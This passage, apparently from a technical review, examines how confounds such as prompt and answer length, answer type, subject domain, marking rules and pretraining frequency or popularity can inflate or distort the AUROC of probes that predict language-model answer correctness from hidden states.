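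A rise like this could occur because the regression removed noise and uncovered a real signal. To test this, each feature's values were shuffled among the customers before the regression, which left no signal to uncover. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features and 0.99 after the regression. Across ten benchmark datasets, regressing out the target improved decision trees on eight, random forests and neural networks on seven, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five, while logistic regression got worse, as expected.

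Real confounds are weaker than the target, and the size of the leak depends on several conditions.

- **Skewed features.** The authors generated 100 random features with no relation to the target and regressed the target out of them. With skewed features, a random forest then explained 23% of the target's variance. With normally distributed features it explained none.
- **Many features.** In a simulation with an ordinary confound, regression barely changed performance with one skewed feature, but with 100 it raised the variance explained from about zero to 18%.
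- **A strong link between confound and target.** In a study that diagnosed attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 features of speech, patients' depression scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis. Regressing depression out raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.91. With shuffled features it was still 0.84.
- **Coarse values.** Rounding a random feature to one decimal place was enough to create a large leak where the unrounded feature had none.

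*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a smaller case from real data, where predictions got slightly worse when the researchers left sex, age and education in. They attribute the difference to leakage, because all three were strongly related to the scores they wanted to predict.

The shuffling test can be applied unchanged to correctness probes. The researcher shuffles the hidden states among the questions, leaves the confound and the right-or-wrong labels in place, and reruns the whole procedure. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 means that the regression is supplying the information. The test can miss leakage through a distribution's shape, because that leakage can depend on the relationship between the features and the confound, which shuffling destroys. In one simulation built to leak this way, Hamdan and colleagues detected the leak only when they shuffled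 within each group of the confound, not with the ordinary test. They know of no procedure that can rule leakage out.

### Are hidden states at risk?

Hidden states certainly have many features. The link between confound and correctness is usually weaker than in the demonstrations. In Di Cicco's study, for example, prompt length has an AUROC of 0.657, far below the 1 that the target itself would get. Precision is a borderline case, because many models run in bfloat16, which keeps between two and three significant digits. That is coarse, but much finer than a feature with two values. Skew probably varies by model and layer, and a researcher can measure it from the distribution of each dimension's values across questions.

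The type of probe probably matters more than any of this. Hamdan and colleagues found leakage only with nonlinear models, although they don't rule it out for linear ones. Most correctness probes are linear, and for a logistic probe this leakage looks like a minor worry. For a neural network or a set of decision trees trained on residualized hidden states, the shuffling test is worth running even if AUROC fell after the regression, because a leak can hide part of a larger drop.

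A related effect does affect linear probes. The invented probe that tracks a model's knowledge scores right answers the same way whether the subject is famous or obscure. But regressing out fame subtracts more from the scores of famous subjects, so when we compare a right answer about a famous subject with one about an obscure subject, the obscure one has the higher residualized score 84% of the time. Someone who used these scores to compare subjects would conclude that the model is surer of the obscure facts it knows than of the famous ones.

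He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose a confound is associated with correctness, and a linear score is uncorrelated with the confound but still differs on average between right and wrong answers. Then the score's average must depend on the confound among the right answers, the wrong answers or both. They also found a nonlinear version in chest X-rays, where 88% of the images that showed a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of the rest. Regressing the tube out of the image representations made a neural network better at detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, raising AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 across three models.

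### Why the regression uses training questions only

Hamdan and colleagues fitted each regression on the training data and applied it unchanged to the test data. This prevents data leakage, an older problem in which information from the test set gets into training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found errors of this kind affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. The procedure doesn't prevent confound leakage, because the residual for a test question is still computed from that question's own value of the confound.

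Here the error usually makes the probe look worse than it is. A regression fitted on all the questions forces the residuals of each dimension to be uncorrelated with the confound over the whole set:

$$\sum_{\text{train}} \tilde h_{ij}\,(c_i - \bar c) \;+\; \sum_{\text{test}} \tilde h_{ij}\,(c_i - \bar c) = 0$$

If a dimension happens to rise slightly with the confound among the training questions, it must fall as the confound rises among the test questions. A probe that learns the training pattern can therefore have an AUROC below 0.5 on the test questions.

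The probe should also be trained on the same questions as the regression. Every estimated slope has some error, so on other questions each residual contains a small multiple of the confound, and a linear probe trained on those questions can combine these across thousands of dimensions to recover it. With $d$ dimensions and $n$ questions in the regression, the recovered signal can correlate with the confound at up to about $\sqrt{d/(n+d)}$, which is 0.71 when $d$ and $n$ are both 4,096. On the questions used to fit the regression, the residuals have exactly zero correlation with the confound, so the probe has none of this signal to learn.

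### The swamped baseline

Measuring an increment avoids residuals, but the control can still fail if the question features are lost during preprocessing. This happened in earlier versions of Kirin's study, where principal component analysis (PCA) compressed the added features together with the hidden states and left them with only 0.011% of the weight.

PCA replaces a large set of variables with a few weighted combinations that preserve as much of the total variance as possible. After standardization, every variable has a variance of 1. If 1,000 hidden-state dimensions have correlations of 0.1 with one another, a single combination of them has a variance of about 101. If prompt length is unrelated to them, it contributes a combination with a variance of 1. PCA ranks that combination near the bottom and discards it, even if prompt length predicts correctness well, because PCA never uses the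 labels.

Matching AUROCs for the combined model and the hidden-state probe are a warning sign. In Kirin's affected tests, the two were the same to three decimal places. A researcher who then reports the combined model's AUROC as the probe's performance "controlling for question features" is reporting the uncontrolled figure. The gain over the baseline becomes the probe's AUROC minus the baseline's, which usually understates what the hidden states add.

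Even with Kirin's repair, which compresses only the hidden states, a milder version of the problem can remain if the logistic regression penalizes all squared weights equally. A signal spread over 1,000 redundant dimensions needs only a thousandth of the weight on each, so its total penalty is a thousandth of the penalty on a single question feature with the same effect. Leaving the question features out of the penalty fixes this.

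A simple way to test the repair is to train a model on shuffled hidden states together with the real question features. If the repair worked, the model should score close to the baseline. A score near 0.5 means the hidden states are still swamping the question features.

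## Length, answer type and subject domain

Length, answer type and subject domain are the easiest confounds to measure. A program can count the tokens in a prompt exactly, and many datasets record each question's subject and answer type. Measurement error, which complicates any control for fame or difficulty, is a minor problem here. It is harder to tell whether removing these features also removes others correlated with them.

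### Prompt length

Di Cicco used 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, and the model, Qwen3-4B, passed the tests on 40% of them at its first attempt. The probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model wrote any code. Over 50 random splits of the tasks, the probe's mean AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842 when prompt length was regressed out, while length alone averaged 0.657.

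Di Cicco trained a random forest, boosted decision trees and a small neural network on length alone to see how much any remaining nonlinear effects of length could matter. These models can fit such effects, but they scored between 0.642 and 0.657, no better than logistic regression. Even if the residuals still encoded length perfectly, a probe using only length would therefore score far below 0.842, so the probe that reached 0.842 is also using something else.

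The signal that remains after removing length could be difficulty. The tasks span LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco didn't control for tier. Suppose each tier held a third of the tasks and the model passed 80% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium and 10% of the hard. These invented figures average to the 40% that Di Cicco observed, and a probe that detected only the tier would have an AUROC of 0.82. Removing length might not lower that score much, because length can be a poor guide to difficulty. On competition mathematics problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a prompt's word count had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with how hard students found the problem. Di Cicco's result is therefore good evidence that length doesn't explain the signal, but it provides no evidence against difficulty as the explanation.

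Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested a stronger text baseline on LiveCodeBench. It uses TF-IDF, which represents a prompt by the words it contains and gives more weight to words that are rare in other prompts. The task was to predict whether at least one of five attempts would pass.

| Model | Hidden states | Words in the prompt | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
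| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

A predictor that uses only the prompt's words comes within 0.06 of the hidden-state probe for two models and beats it for the third. The words may reveal a task's topic, source contest or tier. Length captures little of this information, so most of what the prompt's text could reveal about the chance of success remains after controlling for length.

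Length is a stronger baseline in some settings. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, length scored an average of 0.73 across three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe, though one of the sets has only 30 problems.

### Answer length

Because the model produces the answer, the answer's length can be a symptom of not knowing as well as a confound. Controlling for it may therefore remove part of what the researcher wants to detect. Prompt length cannot be such a symptom, because the model's knowledge does not affect it.

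On mathematics, answer length predicts correctness well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for output length alone across eight models on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. Outside mathematics, the AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, so a detector that relied on length would perform much worse on some benchmarks than its MATH-500 results suggest.

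*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares length with several hallucination detectors on three datasets of factual questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's hidden states vary across them. None of these is a trained probe. The table gives average AUROCs when the prompt included worked examples and another language model marked the answers.

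| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |

The best detector beat the best length score by 0.033 for Llama and 0.019 for Mistral. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so a method that reads hidden states can still mostly measure length.

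Refusals may explain some of this. The marking counted them as hallucinations, and a refusal usually takes a full sentence, while a right answer may take one word. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, Llama refused 692 of 3,610 questions, which made up 27% of the answers marked wrong. But Mistral refused only 117, and the length of a single answer still scored 0.664, so refusals can't explain all of it.

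### When the marking depends on length

A bad marking rule can create a link between length and correctness. Many researchers have marked answers with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference, and counted scores below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is "1813", a full sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 gets a low score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral's answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold, whether or not they were correct.

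In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) work out how marking errors affect a detector's AUROC. Errors unrelated to the detector's score only pull the AUROC towards 0.5. If the errors and the score both depend on length, the AUROC can be too high or too low, and more data won't fix it.

The bias can be large. Suppose a model gives 50 long answers and 50 short ones and is right half the time in each group, so length does not predict correctness. If the marker marks every long answer wrong and every short one accurately, it counts 25 answers as right, all of them short, and 75 as wrong, 50 of them long. A detector that flags all the long answers and only the long answers has an AUROC of 0.83 on these labels and 0.50 on the true ones.

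Similarly, when Mistral's prompt contained no worked examples, the length of a single answer scored 0.908 under ROUGE and 0.644 when a language model marked the same answers. Santilli and colleagues found a bigger reversal across four datasets and four models, where length was competitive when the marking compared words or embeddings but ranked last when a language model marked the answers. The two studies disagree about how useful length is under good marking, but both show that much of its apparent usefulness comes from bad marking.

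Trained probes, which Santilli and colleagues also tested, have a further problem because they are both trained and scored on the labels. A probe trained on ROUGE labels will partly learn to predict long answers. Teplica and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the correct one. This rule has the opposite weakness, since a longer answer is more likely to include the right words.

### What is left after controlling for answer length

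Uncertainty scores can still predict hallucination among responses of similar length, but only for some models. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer from supplied documents and human annotators mark unsupported statements. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. The number of tokens predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75 overall but only 0.54 to 0.57 within the fifths, so dividing the responses into five groups removed most of the effect of length. For Mistral 7B, two scores based on the probability of the answer stayed informative in every fifth, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75. For both Llama models, the same scores were near or below chance.

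Some detectors do much better. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits outputs into four equal groups by length and reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 within those groups for a detector that uses a model's internal states. Length can explain very little of this performance. The AUROC for the longest tenth of outputs is 0.865, but that group contains only 31 outputs.

Length is a particular concern for reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate text. In *U-Space* (2026), length alone reached an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.688 for one of the supervised detectors. When length was controlled for, several methods that need extra generations did worse than predictive entropy, which needs none. The paper's own predictor, U-LENS, lost only 0.018.

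A linear control for reasoning length is risky. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits each model's solutions to MATH-500 into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to 93% in the third and fourth tenths, stayed fairly level, then dropped to 62% in the ninth and 44% in the last. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell gradually, by only about 27 points. A straight line fits DeepSeek-R1's results badly, and a curve fitted to one model would be wrong for the other, so the regression needs to treat each tenth as a separate category and be fitted separately for each model.

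The detector in *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) measures, without a probe, how strongly the model's probabilities favour a few candidates for the first meaningful token of its answer. Across three models and two datasets, this confidence had correlations of −0.11 to −0.25 with answer length. Gabriel and Wang then controlled for correctness rather than length, removing the linear effect of correctness from both confidence and answer length. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the correlations shrank to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA they stayed at −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, and fell to −0.05 for Qwen.

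This tests whether the score varies with length among equally correct answers. The invented knowledge-tracking probe would pass the same test for fame, although regressing out fame lowered its AUROC by 0.10. Gabriel and Wang's check avoids that loss. The remaining association with length on TriviaQA is harder to interpret. The score may be sensitive to length itself, or the model may write longer answers when it is less sure, including some that turn out to be right.

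Answer length helps prediction only when it varies. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, finds that a logistic model using only answer length has an AUROC of 0.843, and that adding confidence and query type raises it only to 0.858. On targeted questions, where all the answers are short, the AUROC for length is 0.449.

### Answer type

Yes/no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $q$ of the questions and otherwise guesses evenly among $k$ options. Then

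$$P(\text{right}) = q + \frac{1-q}{k}$$

A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will get 70% of yes/no questions right, 55% of four-way multiple-choice questions, and about 40% of open-ended ones. If a dataset has equal numbers of yes/no and open-ended questions, a probe that only detects the format gets an AUROC of 0.65, even though the model knows 40% of the answers in both groups.

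Guessing also limits the AUROC of a probe that detects only whether the model knows the answer. Consider a model that answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 40 right because it knows the answer, 30 right by luck and 30 wrong. A perfect detector of knowledge would give the lucky answers the same score as the wrong ones, so its AUROC would be only 0.79.

Seo and colleagues report the expected pattern for Llama 3 8B on Mintaka, a set of trivia questions. The model got 73% of yes/no questions right, 55% of those that asked for a named entity and 40% of those that asked for a number. The researchers also removed the comparison questions, which offer two options, from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each combine two facts. The small text encoder's AUROC for predicting the 8B model's errors then fell from either 0.68 or 0.70 (two of the paper's tables differ) to 0.55. For Llama 3 70B, the AUROC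 fell from 0.64 to 0.55.

Answer type has only a few values, so a researcher can control for it without a regression, either by dropping the two-option questions or by computing AUROC separately for each type. Dropping the two-option questions also removes the lucky guesses, which remain in the data if AUROC is computed by type.

### Subject domain

A model's accuracy varies with the subject, so a probe can predict correctness by learning to recognize subjects. The variation is extreme in ParaRel, a dataset of 25,133 short factual prompts in 31 domains, each covering one kind of fact, such as a person's field of work. Llama 3 8B answered nearly all the prompts correctly in some domains and almost none in others.

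Some of these differences come from the answer key. For a ParaRel question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, the key accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If the model often gives correct answers that are missing from the key, its answer to any question about a field of work is likely to be marked wrong. A probe can learn this pattern without any information about which facts the model has learned.

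Seo and colleagues propose the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) to measure all such shortcuts together. It relies on the same small text encoder, which turns each question into a vector. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the questions to the large model and mark its answers.
2. Train a classifier on the encoder's vectors to predict which answers are right. The classifier's AUROC is the AQE.
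3. Train a classifier of the same design on the large model's hidden states.
4. Subtract the AQE from this second AUROC.

$$\text{model-side contribution} \approx \text{AUROC}(\text{hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{encoder vectors})$$

The ParaRel experiment has two versions. In the original, the training and test questions come from the same 15 domains. In the other, the test questions come from the remaining 16 domains, so a classifier can't score well by learning which domains the model is good at.

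| Answering model | Domains in training and test | Encoder (AQE) | Hidden-state probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Same | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | Different | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | Same | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 70B | Different | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.15 |

ParaRel is the safest of the datasets to rely on. The HotpotQA figures conflict, and one of them repeats the value for a different dataset. The differences reported for Mintaka don't match the AUROCs they should come from.

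The table shows that correctness on ParaRel was predictable mostly from the question's domain. An encoder with no access to Llama scored within 0.06 of a probe on Llama's hidden states, and both scores fell sharply when the domains changed. An AUROC near 0.89 on this dataset, if the domains aren't separated, therefore mainly measures how well a classifier recognizes types of question.

A much simpler score also beat the 8B model's probe on different domains. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged its probabilities for the most likely first tokens. This score was 0.692 on the original domains and 0.731 on the different ones, where the probe reached 0.703. An average of a few probabilities can encode little about a question's subject, which may be why the score did not fall when the domains changed.

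Besides changing the shortcut, separating the domains requires both classifiers to work on kinds of question they have never seen. The encoder's classifier didn't transfer, scoring only 0.576, but one trained on the new domains might find plenty of information in the questions. The probe could also rely on features that transfer better, such as how famous the subject is. A more direct test would compare right and wrong answers within each domain. ParaRel could support this, since it averages about 800 prompts per domain.

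### Do AUROCs add up?

Subtracting one AUROC from another assumes that the contributions of different sources of information add up. Raw AUROCs don't add up, because two useless sources score 0.5 each and 0.5 together. Gains over chance don't always add up either. If they did, two sources that each score 0.80 alone would together score 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.10, but AUROC can't exceed 1.

How two signals do combine depends on how they are related. In a simple case, both are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and they are independent within each of those groups. Let $z$ be the value that the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$ turns into the AUROC, so that $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(z)$. Then the best combination of the two signals satisfies

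$$z_{\text{both}}^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2$$

Two signals that each score 0.80 alone score 0.88 together. Subtracting the first signal's score from the combined score would credit the second with only 0.08, although the two are equally good. A stronger question-side baseline leaves less room for any other signal to show a gain.

Seo and colleagues take the larger differences on ParaRel with separated domains as a sign that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone. With the 8B figures, however, the formula implies that the model-side signal alone would score 0.78 in the original version and 0.69 with separated domains. For the 70B model, it falls from 0.75 to 0.68. The formula's assumptions are too simple for these to be reliable estimates, but they show that the difference can double while the signal gets weaker.

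The pattern also isn't general. Seo and colleagues built a dataset called Explain, in which the model writes a longer explanation of a named person, book or event. When they separated the domains in this dataset, the difference for the 8B model shrank from 0.15 to 0.07.

Seo and colleagues describe their method as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides a result among the factors behind it. A Shapley value averages what a factor adds over every order in which the factors can be added, but the AQE uses only the order that starts with the question-side information. The other order would require the AUROC of the model-side information alone, which is what the method is meant to estimate.

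It would be better to measure how much adding the hidden states improves prediction over the encoder's vectors alone. This would still understate the model-side signal when the encoder baseline is strong, but the result would no longer depend on whether the hidden states contain everything the encoder's vectors do.

### Is a small encoder ignorant enough?

The AQE's other premise is that the encoder holds no information related to the large model's knowledge. Seo and colleagues argue that a network of 22.7 million parameters can store very few facts, so whatever it does store should be independent of that knowledge.

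A small encoder that stores few facts isn't necessarily independent of the large model. If it picks up any facts or names in training, they are probably the ones that occur most often in text, and the large model is especially likely to know those too. An encoder could also represent a familiar name differently from an unfamiliar one without storing any facts about the person. A classifier trained on thousands of Llama's right and wrong answers could learn to use that difference. The AQE would then include some of the model's knowledge of famous subjects, and the subtraction would remove it from the model-side contribution.

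The encoder can also err in the opposite direction, by missing features of the question that a large model's hidden state may encode, such as ambiguous wording or the need for several steps of reasoning. The AQE is then too low, and subtracting it leaves the effect of those features in the estimate of self-knowledge. Cencerrado and colleagues used a larger encoder, with 3,072 numbers per question. A larger encoder is less likely to miss such features but more likely to encode facts, so it can't rule out both kinds of error. Using another full-sized language model as the control makes both effects stronger.

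Because the two errors work in opposite directions, the AQE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much can be predicted from the question alone. A researcher can at least test for the first error by trying to predict each subject's fame from the encoder's vectors. If that works within a single domain, part of the AQE comes from the subjects' fame rather than the type of question.

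## How often the subject appeared in the training text

To control for a subject's fame when testing a probe, a researcher first has to measure it. Several measures are available, and they can give different results for the same question.

### Mentions, co-occurrences and page views

For a question about a subject $s$ with the right answer $o$, pretraining frequency can mean how often the training text mentions the subject or how often it states the fact. During training, a model processes text in sequences of fixed length, and two counts over those sequences matter here:

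$$n(s) = \text{occurrences of } s \text{ in all sequences}, \qquad n(s, o) = \text{sequences that contain both } s \text{ and } o$$

The mention count $n(s)$ measures how much text about the subject the model was trained on. The co-occurrence count $n(s, o)$ is an imperfect proxy for the number of times the text states the fact, because two names can appear together for many reasons. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which occur together so often that a model may wrongly output Chicago as his birthplace.

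Getting these counts requires the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, obtained them for OLMo, a family of models whose training text, Dolma, is public. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,488 subjects and answers, which took about a day on 900 processors. They counted two terms as co-occurring only when both were in the same sequence, since a long document can span several. Counts over whole documents are about 6% higher.

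Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers usually use $v(s)$, the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, as a proxy for $n(s)$, the number of times the subject appears in that text. Page views only approximate $n(s)$, and they don't measure how often any particular fact about the subject appears. They also depend on the period and the language edition of Wikipedia.

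Most of these counts need a log transform before regression because they range from a handful to millions. Suppose a model answers 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of questions correctly about subjects with 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million page views, respectively. Accuracy has a correlation of 1 with the logarithm of page views but only 0.76 with page views themselves. A researcher who regresses out raw page views will therefore leave part of the effect of popularity in the probe's score, even if page views measure popularity perfectly.

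### How much frequency matters depends on the model and the task

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, traces the link between a subject's frequency in training text and a model's accuracy to two papers from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues connected factual accuracy to co-occurrence in pretraining text, and Mallen and colleagues connected it to the entity's popularity. PopQA, the question set from Mallen and colleagues, is still a common test for correctness probes.

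Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements and sorted the subjects into three bins by monthly page views. The model was right 5% of the time in the lowest bin and 52% of the time in the highest.

Wikipedia page views can predict accuracy well for one model and poorly for another. Brzezinka collected 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, split them into ten equal groups by views on Polish Wikipedia, and tested several models on a sample of them. Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, correctly answered 6% of questions about the least-viewed group and 68% about the most-viewed. Qwen3-14B, which has more parameters but no special training in Polish, reached only 16% on the most-viewed group. A regression that controls for popularity therefore has to be fitted separately for each model.

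On some tasks, frequency hardly matters. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to assign phrases in hospital discharge notes to numeric codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical concepts. When the phrases were already marked, 14% to 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.04.

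Born and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against frequency than it seems, because they counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training text. They also seem to have used raw counts. It probably matters too that they counted mentions of a concept rather than its co-occurrences with the answer. A doctor who writes "hypertension" has no reason to write its SNOMED code beside it, so a concept can be mentioned very often and still rarely appear with its code. Controlling for mentions would then remove almost nothing, even if the co-occurrence count predicted the errors well.

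Frequency can even work in the opposite direction from what people expect. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. All eight model settings made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple preference for famous names would have led to more. GPT-5.2 with high thinking effort was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% otherwise.

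The question design may explain this. The deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, so a model benefits from knowing a lot about that person. "The subject" of such a question is therefore ambiguous, and a researcher who controlled only for the fame of the right answer would be controlling for the wrong variable.

Hu and colleagues also tested three hidden-state detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to these questions and got AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66. Probes often do better on ordinary trivia, where models tend to be right more often about famous subjects. We'd expect this gap if fame helps trivia probes, but the scientist questions are also harder to judge for other reasons. For example, the models often answered them wrong despite getting the relevant facts right when asked about them separately.

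### Hidden states carry frequency

Frequency can inflate a probe's score only if the probe can recover something related to frequency from the hidden state. Evidence that probes can do this comes from two quite different kinds of experiment.

Merullo and colleagues studied 24 relations, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. For each relation, they approximated everything the model does between the subject and the answer with a single linear map:

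$$h_{\text{answer}} \approx W h_{\text{subject}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{subject}}$ is the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and $h_{\text{answer}}$ is the final hidden state, from which the model produces its answer. They estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation. They tested the map by using it to edit a subject's hidden state, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet, and recording how often the edit worked.

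The success rate for a relation correlated more strongly with the average co-occurrence count of its subjects and answers (0.82) than with the separate mention counts for subjects (0.66) or answers (0.59). On average, the edits worked more than 90% of the time once the co-occurrence count passed roughly 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (another open model, with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether training had just begun or had finished, as long as the count was high enough.

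This pattern looks more like a threshold than a straight line. If the information that a correctness probe uses also forms around a threshold, a linear regression on log frequency would remove only part of frequency's effect, and fitting a separate level for each tenth of the frequency range would be safer. However, the thresholds describe averages over whole relations, so the change could be more gradual for individual facts. A low count also doesn't rule out knowledge. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text, yet the model named the correct constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples.

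Merullo and colleagues also trained a random forest to estimate how often an answer occurred in the model's training text. Its inputs were the model's accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and measures of how well the linear map worked. For relations left out of the forest's training, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The typical error was a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 when the forest used only the accuracy and the probability. Estimates of co-occurrence counts were barely better than guessing the average.

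Individual estimates could be far off. The true count for "Princess Diana" was 27,094, but a forest fitted on OLMo and applied to GPT-J estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. These measures describe how well a map between hidden states works, so they don't show that a linear probe could recover frequency from one hidden state.

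Brzezinka uses a method closer to an ordinary correctness probe. For each of twelve models, a logistic regression used the hidden state at the last token of a one-sentence Polish question, such as "Who is X?", to separate well-known Polish entities from 240 invented ones. The table shows the rank correlation between the regression's familiarity score and log page views among the real entities only, averaged over athletes, cities, writers and musicians.

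| Model | Training in Polish | Correlation with log page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | Built for Polish | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No special focus | 0.19 |
| PLLuM-8B, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Further training on Polish text | 0.36 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | No special focus | 0.10 |
| PLLuM-12B, based on Mistral NeMo 12B | Further training on Polish text | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 12B | No special focus | 0.09 |
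| Qwen3-14B | No special focus | 0.11 |

The probe was trained on the most popular 30% of the real entities, which makes its score depend somewhat on popularity. This can't fully explain the dependence, because the same procedure produced almost none in Gemma and Qwen. The language of the question doesn't seem to have held Gemma back either, since asking it in English with the name unchanged didn't help.

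The most informative rows are those for the two PLLuM models and the models they are based on. Each pair has the same architecture and splits names into the same tokens, and the names and page views are identical, so the difference within each pair must come from the additional training. The fame that this probe picks up therefore partly reflects how much text about the subject the particular model was trained on, which makes frequency awkward to classify as a question feature.

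### Errors about popular subjects

A probe that relied on frequency alone would be good at catching errors about obscure subjects but useless for famous ones. Cheang and colleagues report a very similar pattern, although they explain it differently.

They divided Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by whether the model had relied on the subject's name. To test this, they stopped later tokens from getting information from the name through attention, and measured how much the model's predicted answer changed. If it changed more than the average for right answers, they called the error an associated hallucination. A typical example is saying that Obama was born in Chicago. They called the rest unassociated hallucinations, where the model gives a plausible city for someone it has hardly any information about.

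| Subject's popularity | Right | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bin | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest bin | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Detection methods based on the model's internal signals separated right answers from unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end of that range is no better than chance. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether what it recalls is true.

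Popularity alone could be tested as a predictor on 100 questions from the lowest bin and 100 from the highest, by scoring questions about popular subjects 1 and the rest 0. Popular subjects account for 52 of the 57 right answers (91%), 34 of the 128 unassociated errors (27%) and 14 of the 15 associated errors (93%). This score would have an AUROC of 0.82 for right answers against unassociated errors and 0.49 for right answers against associated errors.

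These figures are close to the real detectors' results, particularly in the failure on associated errors. They somewhat overstate how well popularity separates the answers, because the calculation leaves out the middle bin, where the separation would be weaker. Still, a detector could show most of this pattern without any information about whether the model was recalling something.

Frequency is also reflected in the length of these hidden-state vectors. In the middle layers, vectors for subjects with unassociated errors were about 5% shorter than those for subjects the model answered correctly about, while vectors for subjects with associated errors were about the same length. Cheang and colleagues cite earlier work that found longer vectors for entities that appear more often in training text.

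In the highest bin, a third of the answers are unassociated errors, even though the subjects are famous. If the detectors still separate these errors from right answers with an AUROC near 0.9, they are probably responding to recall. If the AUROC falls towards 0.5, they were mostly responding to popularity.

### What page views leave unexplained

Gottesman and Geva (2024) made an early comparison between a probe and popularity in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. Their probe, KEEN, predicts what share of questions about a subject a model will answer correctly. The model is given the sentence "This document describes [name]", and KEEN uses the hidden states at the last token of the name, averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model.

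That sentence contains no question, so KEEN's prediction can depend only on the subject's name, not on a question's length or expected answer type. KEEN was trained and tested on 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each, and the test subjects were not used in training.

| Model | KEEN's correlation with accuracy | Page views' correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.30 |
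| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.25 |
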